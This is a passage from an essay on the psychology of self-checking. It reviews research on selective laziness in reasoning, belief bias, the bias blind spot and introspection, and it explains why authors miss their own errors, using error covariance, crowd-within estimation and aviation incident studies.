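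Trouche and colleagues argue that excluding so many participants was cautious. Of the people who claimed to have noticed, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem the researchers had altered. On that stricter test, the share who noticed was about 17% or 18%. Many of the excluded participants may therefore have been fooled, and said they had noticed only because the description of the trick sounded familiar. The excluded participants also rejected bad arguments more often than good ones on most of the unaltered problems, so in that respect they treated strangers' arguments much as the others did.

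Some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a mismatch if the experimenters seemed unreliable. Some of those who say nothing may half-notice and assume that the record is right and their memory wrong. To check whether people kept quiet for fear of losing their payment, Trouche and colleagues assured half of the people in Experiment 2 that they would be paid whatever they said. Of these, 48% reported the swap, compared with 44% of the rest, so this fear seems not to have mattered. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested whether choice blindness comes from a wish to meet social demands, and its data did not support the idea.

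### Is it ownership or disagreement?

A more serious problem for the inference is that the researchers changed two things at once. The analyst believed that none of the fruits were organic when she wrote her argument, but when she read it as a stranger's, she also believed that her own answer had been different. She might have become stricter because she thought the argument was someone else's, or because she no longer agreed with its conclusion.

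Psychologists have known for decades that agreement matters. *Belief bias*, as *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* defines it, is the tendency to judge a deductive argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, many people will accept that since all flowers need water and roses need water, roses must be flowers. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. One explanation, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls the *selective scrutiny* account, is that people accept arguments for believable conclusions uncritically and reason more thoroughly when the conclusion is unbelievable. (The same work lists rival explanations. On one of them, people who reject a conclusion search for counterexamples to it.)

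On the selective scrutiny account, people can produce the results Trouche and colleagues found without being especially lenient towards their own work. They fail to scrutinise their own arguments because they agree with the conclusions, which is also why they fail to scrutinise a friend's. Trouche and colleagues accept most of this. They note that their results resemble those on belief bias, and they describe selective laziness as superficial checking of any argument whose conclusion one shares, including other people's. They compared authors with readers who disagree to match what happens when two people try to convince each other.

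Who should check a report, though, depends on which explanation is right. Any colleague would do if authorship causes the leniency, but if agreement causes it, a colleague who also thinks that the price rise cut sales will let the analyst's weak argument through much as she did, and she should look for someone who doubts it. A fairer test would also show people their own argument as a stranger's while truthfully reminding them that they gave the same answer. If they still became stricter, ownership would matter in itself. Neither experiment included this condition.

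The label may also have had a simpler effect, because people tend to keep whatever answer they think is theirs. Doing nothing meant accepting an argument while writing it, but rejecting it after the swap. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested how strong this tendency is when there are no arguments to weigh. In the first of four experiments, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. For one country, someone who had guessed 65 would read that she had guessed 76 and that another participant had guessed 65, and could then revise her estimate.

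If people had remembered the reasons for their original guess, they should have leaned towards it even when it was labelled as another participant's. In all four experiments they leaned towards the number labelled as their own. Time pressure didn't weaken this preference, which suggests that they weren't inventing reasons for it either. The researchers think people are wary by default of what others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly.

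This tendency to stick with the answer labeled as one's own could explain a good part of the 56% and 58% of arguments that people rejected in the logic experiments, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. That difference might come from scrutiny, as the researchers believe, or from which answer people were told was theirs. People who had written bad arguments always saw the right answer presented as their own, while those who had written good arguments saw a wrong one. Some may have kept the right answer because it looked right once they saw it, without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

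Another way to test whether the label has an effect is to vary how much people trust the source of an argument. Mercier and Sperber reported in 2019 that people's evaluation of equally strong arguments did not seem to depend on whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They were referring to a study by Trouche, Shao and Mercier, *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019), which covers four experiments with arguments that, like a mathematical proof, settle the question if they are sound. Trust in the source did sometimes make a difference in these experiments. Judging by reaction times and later problems of the same type, it affected how many times people considered an argument but had no direct effect on how they evaluated it.

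People's confidence in the answer that the argument challenged made no difference. This counts slightly against the idea that people resist arguments in proportion to how firmly they disagree, at least on questions with a provable answer. Few of the arguments in an analyst's report concern such questions.

As of October 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have published a direct replication, although one may exist. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper about science and tacit knowledge, still cites the finding as the result of "one study". The original team's second experiment reproduced the first, but with the same method, the same kind of online participants and one of the same syllogisms. It would be useful to test the swap on arguments that people care about, such as those in their own reports.

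### Is laziness a flaw?

Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers behind these experiments, had already proposed a theory with fellow cognitive scientist Dan Sperber that would explain the results. They pointed out that researchers had studied in detail how people reason but had hardly asked why. Mercier and Sperber think the answer seemed obvious, since most people assume that reasoning exists to help the individual reach better beliefs and decisions. According to their *argumentative theory of reasoning*, this ability evolved for use between people. We produce reasons to justify ourselves and convince others, and we evaluate other people's reasons to decide whether to believe them.

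If that is right, laziness in producing arguments makes sense. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, explain that a speaker who persuades her audience with the first argument that comes to mind doesn't need a better one. If she fails, the audience will tell her and usually offer a counter-argument, which helps her improve her case. Working out the perfect argument in advance would waste effort, because she can't be sure what this audience will object to. Listeners, however, can be misled if they accept bad arguments, so they benefit from being careful. On this view, an analyst who sends off a weak explanation of the sales figures is acting sensibly if somebody will argue with her, but not if she is the only one who checks it.

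A simpler explanation is that people avoid mental effort. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) describe an influential view that our judgement is often biased because we minimise effort and replace hard questions with easier ones. A lazy reasoner would behave much like Mercier and Sperber's speaker. On this account, the analyst stops at her first plausible explanation because going on is tiring, and we need no evolutionary purpose to explain why. She is stricter with a stranger's argument because it contradicts her, which gives her a reason to make the effort.

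The experiments with swapped arguments don't distinguish between these explanations, because under both we would expect authors to produce weak arguments and readers who disagree to pay closer attention. The theories differ most in what they imply about discussion. If reasoning is built for argument, people should be good at recognising a sound case against their own view, even on problems they can't solve alone.

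When a problem has a provable answer, people can often be persuaded that their own answer is wrong. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against their answers, and many switched to the correct one. Mercier and Sperber cite dozens of experiments in which groups worked on such problems together, and one person with the right answer could nearly always convince the rest. This evidence favours the argumentative theory but doesn't settle the matter, because group discussion might simply force people to make an effort they would otherwise avoid.

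Readers don't always recognise a sound argument, either. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $20, but many people subtract the $10 that he seems to lose by buying the horse back at a higher price. The psychologists Macchi and Bagassi found that people who made this mistake didn't change their minds on seeing the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their error. Mercier and Sperber reply that their prediction concerns groups, not exchanges between a participant and an experimenter. In an older study, people who had got the problem wrong did switch when the right answer came up in their group. They also concede that these results are hard to interpret without more detail on the procedures. Still, the horse problem shows that people can reject someone else's correct argument after seeing it.

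Whether people think harder about another person's reasoning also seems to depend on what they expect of that person. In *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, Mata, Fiedler and colleagues (2013) ran three studies in which people examined answers to reasoning problems. The researchers sometimes attributed the answers to other people and sometimes presented the same answers without attribution. Participants who believed that others were more prone to bias than they were, a tendency known as the *bias blind spot*, were better at spotting errors and solving the problems when the answers were attributed to other people. Participants without that belief tended to do better when the answers were unattributed.

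The second study traced the improvement to more deliberate thinking. In the third, the gains and losses carried over to unrelated problems people solved afterwards, so the label seems to have changed how people thought in general. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* reports that the more deliberate thinkers in the 2013 research generally expected other people to answer incorrectly.

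Mata and colleagues compared other people's answers with anonymous ones, not with the participant's own, and participants read answers instead of full arguments. Their studies therefore don't directly test selective laziness. But they cast doubt on the idea that a stranger's name on a piece of work is enough to make everyone more careful. Mercier and Sperber can accommodate this, since they expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort listeners put into understanding the reasons. An analyst who thinks her colleague reasons at least as well as she does may read the colleague's report less critically than an anonymous one.

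## Seeing bias in others and not in oneself

In Mata and colleagues' studies, people with a *bias blind spot*, the belief that they are less biased than others, reasoned better about answers attributed to someone else. Psychologists usually measure the blind spot by asking people to rate how prone they and others are to various biases, so someone with a large one doesn't necessarily miss many errors. But people who are sure their judgement is sound have little reason to recheck it.

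Suppose the analyst argued against the price rise when her company was planning it. Sales have since fallen, and her report blames the price rise. Her colleague remembers her objection and suspects that she wants to be proved right. When the analyst asks herself whether she is biased, she notices no such wish. She remembers going through the figures and trying to be fair, so she concludes that she has been objective.

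The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this the *introspection illusion* in a 2009 chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*. People assess their own bias by examining their thoughts, feelings and intentions. Most biases leave no conscious trace, so people find nothing and take this as evidence that they are unbiased. They can't observe other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their behavior.

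People can catch slips by comparing the result with what they intended. That comparison doesn't help the analyst notice her own bias, because she intended to be fair and remembers being fair.

### How biased people say they are

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as the *self-serving bias*, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

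Stanford students might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80, and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. But some of these students must have been wrong, since the members of a class can't on average be less biased than its average member.

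These students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. People eventually notice these failings in themselves, because they feel the fear or miss the deadline. The students didn't claim to be less prone to them than their classmates. This fits the introspection account, which predicts that people will claim to be less biased than others only when the bias has no effects they would notice.

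Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that another team replicated the 2002 results in preregistered experiments. In their own two experiments, with 1,057 Canadians and Americans, they found the blind spot for every bias they asked about.

| Survey | People | Scale | Own rating | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, eight biases, against the average American | 24 | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
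| Pronin and colleagues, same biases, against classmates | 30 | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Pronin and colleagues, three failings people notice, against classmates | 30 | 1–9 | 5.68 | 5.05 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | 653 | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |
| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | 404 | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.84 |

These numbers don't measure how many errors people found or missed. A person who rates herself at 4 and others at 5 may be right about both. The averages show that some people must be wrong about themselves, but not which people.

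Part of the gap may also come from the way researchers ask the question. Mandel and colleagues point out that participants read that people in general show a certain bias before they rate the average person. Participants who believe this will give the average person a high rating, but they learn little about themselves from it. In the first experiment, 74% of participants put others above the middle of the scale, while 50% put themselves there. Ratings of oneself also varied more than ratings of others, as this explanation predicts.

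The second result is weak evidence, because people differ from one another, while all of them were rating the same average respondent. The wording may still matter. Between their first two surveys, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions, and the gap shrank, though they had also changed the comparison group. But if the wording explained the whole gap, students should also have rated their classmates as more prone to the planning fallacy than themselves, and they didn't.

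### Denying a bias one has just shown

Pronin and colleagues also asked people about judgements they had just made. In one study, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. These 79 then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures. Only 24% said they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

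Any one of these students might have been right, but about 60 of the 91 stood by a better-than-average rating, and only about half of the 91 could have deserved one. So at least a dozen or so must have kept a mistaken rating after reading a description of that mistake.

In another study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had scored in the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had scored in the 30th. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described people's tendency to think well of tests they do well on, and asked students how much the scores had influenced their own view of the test and their partner's. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in those 15 pairs rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 on average and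 the influence on themselves at 3.57. When they were asked whether the evaluations reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

This experiment has the same problem as the one with the swapped logic arguments. Partners always had opposite scores, so the student also disagreed with the other person's judgement. Pronin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition in which people judged a response identical to their own. People who assume they see things as they are will naturally suspect anyone who sees them differently, a habit the researchers call *naive realism*. If that produced the gap, a student who failed the test might see little bias in someone else who failed it and complained.

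### Testing the introspection account

The most direct test is Pronin and Kugler (2007), *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, whose experiments Pronin's chapter describes. Some participants took a social intelligence test, and all of them were told they had done badly. They thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half also heard a recording of the test-taker thinking aloud.

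Observers saw more bias in test-takers who were harsher about the test (a correlation of .48). Among the test-takers themselves, the correlation was only .17 and not statistically significant, so those who had criticised the test hardly saw themselves as more biased than those who had praised it. A second study, in which people rated their own traits, had the same pattern, with correlations of .34 for observers and .09 for the people themselves.

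That is what we would expect if people ignore their own behaviour, but the studies were small, with 27 test-takers in one and 32 participants in the other, according to the chapter. By a rough calculation, the difference between a correlation of .17 among 27 people and the observers' .48 could be due to chance, however many observers there were. The thoughts people reported are stronger evidence. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers, and 1 of the 32 people rating their traits, showed any awareness while thinking aloud that they might be biased. If they had searched their thoughts for bias, nearly all would have found none.

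Pronin and her colleagues also tested whether people treat their own annoyance as a sign of bias. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to cut the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern United States by 20%. Nearly all opposed it, but the north-easterners had more reason to be annoyed. The experimenter told some students that the purple paper used for the materials irritated people. North-easterners who could blame the paper for their annoyance rated themselves as less biased than those who couldn't. The difference only just reached significance, but it is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed what the annoyance seemed to mean.

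Mandel and colleagues found less support for Pronin and Kugler's view that people mostly look inside their own heads when they judge themselves, and mostly consider how people generally behave when they judge others. They asked 404 people how they had arrived at their ratings. In both cases, participants said they had relied more on general behaviour than on their own thoughts, though the difference was a little smaller when they judged themselves. How closely people fitted the predicted pattern explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

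For this result, people had to introspect to report how they judged. If Pronin is right that introspection is a poor guide to one's own mind, their reports of whether they had used it are doubtful too. The same doubt would apply to the parts of Pronin and Kugler's work in which participants described their own strategies.

In another of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, students read an article about how little people know of the unconscious influences on them. These students then showed no blind spot, unlike students who had read something unrelated. Pronin takes this as evidence that overvaluing introspection causes the blind spot. But the students may only have become more willing to call themselves biased, just as players of the *Bad News* game became more willing to distrust headlines. The experiment didn't test whether the students could tell which of their judgements were biased.

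### Whether cognitive ability helps

West, Meserve and Stanovich tested in 2012 whether more intelligent people know their own weaknesses better. They used biases from research on reasoning, such as *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. According to Mandel and colleagues, people who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had larger blind spots. The size of their blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they were on actual tasks.

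Some of those measures were participants' own reports of their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and people may misremember or inflate these. A 2015 study that also relied on such reports found no relation between the size of people's blind spots and their verbal scores, and a small negative one with their maths scores. Mandel and colleagues therefore gave people a short ability test. Higher scorers had larger blind spots in both experiments, but the correlation was only .20. Their blind spots were larger in the first experiment because they rated themselves as less biased, and in the second because they rated others as more biased.

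In the second experiment, participants also did tasks designed to bring out each of six biases. Higher scorers were less biased on three of them, including belief bias, so ability did protect people somewhat. But people who claimed to be less prone to a bias than others were not reliably less biased on the matching task, except for the *halo effect*, in which a good general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. Each person did only one version of one task per bias, which is a crude measure and could have missed a modest relation. Still, even a clever analyst's belief that she is less biased than her colleagues is poor evidence that she is.

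### The same decisions under an algorithm's name

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, came closer to measuring detection, because people judged particular decisions. Participants assessed their own decisions, and those of algorithms trained on those decisions, for biases including age, gender and racial bias. They saw more bias in the algorithms' decisions.

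An algorithm might exaggerate the biases in the decisions it learns from, which would justify seeing more bias in its output. To rule out this explanation, the researchers also showed participants their own ratings labeled as an algorithm's. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, participants still saw more bias in the same ratings when these were attributed to an algorithm than when they were presented as their own.

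The word "algorithm" might itself also make people suspicious. But participants saw bias in the algorithms' decisions about as well as in other people's, so their own decisions seem to be the exception. Unlike the swapped logic arguments, this method doesn't depend on convincing people that they had decided differently, so it is better evidence that ownership matters independently of disagreement.

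Celiktutan and colleagues found that people were more likely to think that irrelevant attributes such as race had influenced the algorithm than that they had influenced themselves. There was no such difference for relevant attributes such as user reviews. This is partial evidence that participants were not simply stricter with algorithms, because a general readiness to see influence in algorithms should have produced a difference for both kinds of attribute. A full check would also count how often participants saw bias in decisions known to be unbiased.

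The researchers paid some participants a bonus if their judgements of bias matched those of another participant who had seen the same decisions. These participants still saw more bias in the algorithms than in themselves, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the difference. But the bonus rewarded agreement with another person, who could also be wrong. Participants were also more likely to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm than their own. This matters because the analyst won't revise a conclusion she considers fair.

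### Forecasts and estimates

People also seem to be worse at predicting how long their own work will take than how long other people's will. Pronin's chapter describes a 1994 study in which Buehler and colleagues asked students when they or others would finish projects such as an honours thesis. The students were too optimistic about themselves and more accurate about others. When predicting for themselves, they had thought about how hard they meant to work rather than how long such projects had taken them before. Their predictions improved when the researchers told them to focus on their past behaviour.

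Researchers could check the students' confidence against what happened, which they cannot do with ratings of bias. But predicting when a thesis will be finished differs from spotting an error in it, and nobody could judge the same thesis both as their own and as someone else's.

In studies of advice-taking by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people made an estimate, saw another person's, and could then revise their own. They moved towards the advice, but less than they should have if they had no reason to think themselves the better judge.

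Suppose the analyst and her colleague each forecast next month's sales, and each is typically off by 10 units, with independent errors. If she ignores his forecast, she will still typically be off by 10. If she averages the two, she will be off by about 7.1, and if she puts 70% of the weight on her own, by about 7.6. Favoring her own forecast somewhat therefore reduces her accuracy only slightly, far less than ignoring his would.

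Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's. This explanation doesn't fit Trouche and colleagues' life-expectancy experiments well, since participants favoured a number that was merely labelled as their own. Perhaps they had few reasons for their estimates, since most people guess at life expectancy in a distant country.

### Self-regard or missing evidence

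The obvious explanation for the blind spot is vanity, since people dislike thinking of themselves as biased. In Pronin and colleagues' third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with the average traveller that day on 16 biases. Independent raters had judged how badly each bias reflects on a person and how aware people are of showing it. The worse a bias looked, the less susceptible the travellers claimed to be compared with others (a correlation of .70). The correlation with how unaware people are of showing a bias was weaker (.42) and fell just short of significance.

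Based on these figures, self-regard seems to be the better explanation. But most of the hidden biases also look bad, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They suggest the two overlap because people who notice a failing in themselves and can't get rid of it come to see it as common and forgivable.

Some other results are hard to explain by self-regard alone. The annoyed north-eastern students admitted to more bias, though doing so was no more flattering for them than for the others. In the social intelligence study, the blind spot was largest among students who believed they had done well. They rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. Those who believed they had failed rated their partner at 3.60 and themselves at 3.40, a difference that could easily be chance. If wounded pride were the main cause, they should have had the larger blind spot. But the students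 who believed they had done well also had a flattering score to protect.

The blind spot probably has both motivational and cognitive causes. *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder*, a later review by Pronin and others, allows that it may serve people's wish to think well of themselves, but also traces it to naive realism. Celiktutan and colleagues report that both motivated reasoning and ordinary cognitive processes help explain why people see more bias in algorithms than in their own decisions.

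The non-motivational account can mean two things. People may rely on their own thoughts because they can't see anyone else's, or because they trust their own more. In Pronin and Kugler's experiments, observers who heard a test-taker's thoughts saw as much bias as observers who didn't, and most of those asked about the recordings considered them genuine. Pronin concludes that people value their own thoughts more, and don't just have more access to them, though listening to someone think aloud for a few minutes is not much like having the thoughts oneself. If Pronin is right, the analyst won't win over her suspicious colleague by telling him how carefully she weighed the figures.

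## Why the errors an author leaves behind are the ones the author cannot see

Suppose the analyst has none of the failings described so far. She reads every word on the page, judges her own arguments as strictly as a stranger's, and doesn't think she is less biased than her colleagues. Someone else will probably still find errors in her report that she missed, because each time she checks it, she removes the errors she is good at spotting and leaves the others.

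### What remains after the first check

Suppose an analyst checks her own report, which contains 20 errors. Ten are typing errors, and she has a 90% chance of catching each one. The other ten come from her misunderstanding of how the company records returned goods, and she has only a 10% chance of catching each of those. On average she finds nine typing errors and one of the others, a detection rate of 50%.

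Ten errors remain, and nine of them come from the misunderstanding. If she reads the report again with the same chance of catching each error, she will find 1.8 of the ten on average. A third reading would find about 0.9 of the 8.2 still there. She finds a smaller share each time because the remaining errors are harder for her to see, not because she has become careless.

The analyst's colleague also catches half of all errors, but his weak spots are unrelated to hers, so he finds five of the ten errors she left. He is no better at checking than she is, and either of them would have found ten errors in the original draft. But he finds nearly three times as many of the remaining errors as she can.

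The effect depends on some errors being harder for her to catch than others. If she had a 50% chance of catching each error, her second reading would find about five of the remaining ten, the same as her colleague's. But when some errors are harder for her, even a fairly poor outside reader can be worth asking. One who catches only 30% of errors, and whose weak spots are unrelated to hers, would find about three of the ten.

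Most of the proofreading experiments could not show this effect, because they used planted errors and the authors had not already removed the ones they found easy to catch. Burgoyne found little or no gap, but the gap could still be large in ordinary work, where outsiders usually see a text only after its author has checked it.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

How much a second check adds depends on the chance that both checks miss the same error. If m₁ and m₂ are the average miss rates of the two checks, then

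P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. The formula follows from averaging over the errors. For any single error, the chance that both checkers miss it is the product of each checker's chance of missing it. The average of these products equals the product of the two checkers' average chances plus the covariance, by the definition of covariance.

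In the example, the analyst misses a given typing error on both of her readings 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and an error about returns 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), an average of 41%. Multiplying her average miss rate of 50% on each reading gives only 25%, so the covariance adds 16 percentage points. If she and her colleague each read once, the covariance is zero and 25% of the errors survive.

| Second checker (each catches 50% overall) | Chance that both miss an error | Found of the 10 that remain | Left of the original 20 |
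|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst again | 41% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| A colleague with the same weak spots | 41% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| A colleague with unrelated weak spots | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| A colleague with the opposite weak spots | 9% | 8.2 | 1.8 |

A colleague who learned about returns from the same person as the analyst, and misunderstands them in the same way, is no more likely to catch the resulting errors than the analyst is when rereading the report. Errors that both of them tend to miss are *shared errors*, and they can remain no matter how many people read the report.

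The calculation assumes that one check doesn't affect how carefully someone does the other. If the colleague reads the report less closely because he knows the analyst has already checked it, more errors will remain than the table shows.

### Where the weak spots come from

Authors can miss an error when they check their work against the same false belief that caused it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed incidents that pilots had reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In one, a captain who was new to his aircraft wanted to avoid raising its nose too early before touchdown, so he waited for the automated voice to call out 30 and 20 feet. He did not know that the system omits these calls if the aircraft descends too quickly, and he landed very hard. Waiting for the calls is normally a good rule, but it was wrong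 for that descent. He did what he meant to do, so following the plan more carefully would not have helped.

People can also misread what someone has asked for. Alexander reports that pilots' mistakes of judgement often followed a misunderstanding with air traffic controllers about what the pilots were cleared to do. The analyst might think her manager wants sales before returns when he wants sales after returns. She can then check every figure against the wrong column of the accounts and find that they all match. Rereading the request might reveal the problem, but she has little reason to do so if she thinks she understood it.

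Fixation on a first diagnosis has a similar effect. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats fixation as a failure to revise one's assessment of a situation. Reason's *Human Error* recounts an earlier study in which Woods observed crews handling simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants. The crews noticed many of their errors in carrying out actions, but when they had misjudged the state of the plant, only a newcomer saw the mistake.

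An operator who has decided that a pipe is leaking will tend to attribute each falling gauge reading to the leak, while a newcomer sees the same readings without the diagnosis. But newcomers may also know more than the crew, or just have time to think while the crew is busy with the controls. If the crew briefs a newcomer on the leak, the newcomer might adopt their diagnosis too.

In a 1981 study that Alexander describes, 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulated supertanker control room and made 86 errors. In about a quarter of these, they misidentified the fault. Once the engineers had some evidence that fitted their expectations, they tended to carry on without looking for contrary evidence.

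### How often people catch each kind of error

Real detection rates differ less than the 90% and 10% in the invented example. Alexander summarises a 1984 study by Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87% of their execution errors (which correspond to slips) and 52% of their errors in choosing a method (which correspond to mistakes of judgement).

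If 62 of every 100 errors were errors of execution and 21 were errors of method, as the summary seems to say, about 8 of the first kind and 10 of the second would have survived the first check. Errors of method would then make up more than half of the two kinds together, up from a quarter. If people caught each kind at the same rate on a second check, they would find about 68% of these remaining errors, compared with 78% the first time. The true drop is probably larger, because some errors of method are harder to find than others, and the ones a person missed are likely to be the hardest.

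Rizzo and colleagues found more mixed results in a 1987 study, in which sixteen people searching a database made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them. In one set of tasks, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of the mistakes that came from lack of knowledge. In the other set, they missed 5% and 32%, so lack of knowledge made errors much harder to catch only in that set.

Alexander's data also fit the simple account badly. In the 224 incidents where she could tell who noticed the error, the person who made it caught it in 24%, another crew member in 19%, and air traffic control in 53%. Pilots caught 14% of their own slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes, differences that could easily be due to chance. She still suggests that slips are the easiest to catch, because pilots correct most of them before they lead to anything worth reporting.

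That explanation is plausible, and it involves the same selection as the invented example. An incident database contains the errors that got past the first check, so its slips are the unusual ones that the pilot didn't notice at once. This makes it a poor guide to how often pilots catch each kind of error. The same selection limits what we can learn from a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. A nurse who corrected a dose before giving it would probably not have entered the count.

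One of Alexander's results conflicts with Reason's prediction that people often need someone else to catch their mistakes. When pilots made errors because they lacked the knowledge to handle a new situation, they caught 12 of 24 themselves, compared with 19% of errors in routine actions. Twenty-four cases is a small sample, and the aircraft may have helped pilots notice these errors, since crews most often did so when an action had an unexpected result.

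A pilot can learn as much from an aircraft that speeds up when it should be levelling off as from a colleague. Report writers rarely get such quick feedback.

### Asking the same person twice

Experiments on numerical estimates precisely measure how much a person's second attempt adds to the first. They rely on the fact that averaging two guesses helps when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, their average of 115 is no better, on average, than picking one at random. If the guesses are 110 and 80, their average of 95 is closer than either.

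In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) say that two guesses *bracket* the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. A person's second guess is less likely to do this with their first than another person's guess would be, because it draws on the same knowledge and so tends to be wrong in the same direction.

Vul and Pashler (2008) showed that a second guess can still help. They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, from some people immediately and from others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists the results as mean squared errors (the average squared distance from the truth). Averaging the two guesses cut the error of the first by about 8% when the second came immediately (from 555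 to 508) and by about 18% when it came three weeks later (from 542 to 447).

Steegen and her colleagues repeated the experiment after registering their plan in advance, and averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks. Researchers call this the *crowd within* effect, after the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average guess to be more accurate than most of its members' guesses.

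Herzog and Hertwig compared people's own second guesses with guesses from another person. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, and the first guesses were typically off by about 131 years. Some students then guessed again. Others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess on that basis.

| Students averaged their first guess with | Gain in accuracy | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
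|---|---|---|
| their own plain second guess | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| their own second guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| another student's first guess | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

Another student's guess therefore helped far more than a plain second guess of one's own. But it helped about 3 points more than a second guess made after looking for reasons to doubt the first, and the confidence interval for that difference just included zero.

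It is less clear that looking for reasons helped. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and argued that the instructions mainly made students change more of their answers. With measures of accuracy that don't depend on how many answers stay the same, the advantage of the special instructions disappeared. In a reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cited White and Antonakis's own work among the evidence that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy. The dispute is therefore about the instructions, and the benefit of averaging doesn't depend on them.

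The largest test, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), used about 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a container, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people entered more than once. Averaging ten guesses from one person was, in expectation, slightly less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

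The researchers explain this by splitting the error in a guess into three parts:

error = bias everyone shares + the person's own bias + noise.

A person's bias stays the same from guess to guess while the noise varies, so averaging many of her own guesses removes the noise but not the bias. Averaging across people reduces both. In the casino data, once the researchers controlled for people learning between guesses, personal biases varied about twice as much as the noise. By their formula, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is then only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from one and a half people.

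Neither method removes the bias that everyone shares. In 2015, the average guess was 86% too high, even with the geometric mean, which limits the pull of very large guesses. Only about half of the individual guesses were further from the truth. Personal bias acts like the analyst's misunderstanding of returns, and shared bias acts like a misunderstanding shared by the whole company. The parallel is loose, because guessing a number is different from finding an error in a text, but in both cases a second attempt repeats any mistake that has a lasting cause.

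A person's second guess seems to become more like someone else's as more time passes after the first. When people entered two casino guesses at the same moment, the guesses had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18%. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. People chose for themselves when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the rest. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that a preregistered replication did not find that delay helped.

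### What only the author can see

Guessing how many pearls a glass holds gives a person no special knowledge of the number, but authors know what they meant in their work, which others don't. In another of Alexander's incidents, controllers cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood and meant to set 8,000, but entered 3,000. Someone who had not heard the clearance would have seen an ordinary altitude on the display. The captain could have noticed the error by comparing the display with his intention, and anyone else who knew the clearance could have noticed it too.

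An analyst may be the only person who knows what her report should say. If she means to write that sales fell by 3.8% but types 8.3%, her colleague will read a plausible number and move on, though he would question a fall of 83%. She is better placed than he is to catch errors like this. If she misses the figure when she rereads the report, he could catch it only if he had the accounts in front of him.

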